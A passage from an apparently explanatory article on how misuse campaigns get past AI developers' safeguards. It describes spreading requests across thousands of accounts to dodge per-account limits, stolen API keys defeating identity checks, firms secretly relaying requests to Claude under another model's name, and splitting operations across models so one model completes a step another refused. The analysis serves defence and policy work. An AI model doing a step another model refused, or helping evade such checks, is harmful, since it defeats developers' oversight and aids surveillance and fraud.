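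Limits on each account have a similar weakness. In 2023, Anthropic planned to limit the number of requests to its more dangerous models from each set of login details. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A business running an AI agent could plausibly make that many, so investigators would have to notice what the accounts had in common.

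Identity checks help when the person verified is the person using the model. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it suspects they are reselling access or working from a country it doesn't serve. But a stolen key makes a hacker look like a legitimate customer. Theft would also be a problem for Anthropic's plan to offer its models' advanced biological abilities only to verified users, because a verified laboratory's key would be especially valuable to a thief.

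Users don't always know which model is answering them. Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly sent some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One of these customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from engineers building a system for Chinese police. An investigator who saw only the requests might conclude that these people had chosen Claude and evaded its restrictions, when they thought they were using a Chinese model.

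### One operation, several models

Many users also divided their work among different companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model to suggest replies and check photographs, and a third model to make profile pictures. The hacktivist used agents to check findings from different AI models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to grade the answers it collected from another American developer's model.

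As a result, the developer of the image model used in the dating scheme might have seen only requests for portraits. Anthropic shared what it knew with the other developers, but it could do so only because it had found enough evidence to recognise the scheme.

This also makes it harder to judge a model against a capability threshold. A model that refuses one step of a project may still help with the others, and a less restricted model can do the step it refused. Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether a release is acceptably safe. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that its own adds little risk. That can be a fair judgement about one release, but if several developers each reach it, their models together could let someone complete a project that no single model would support.
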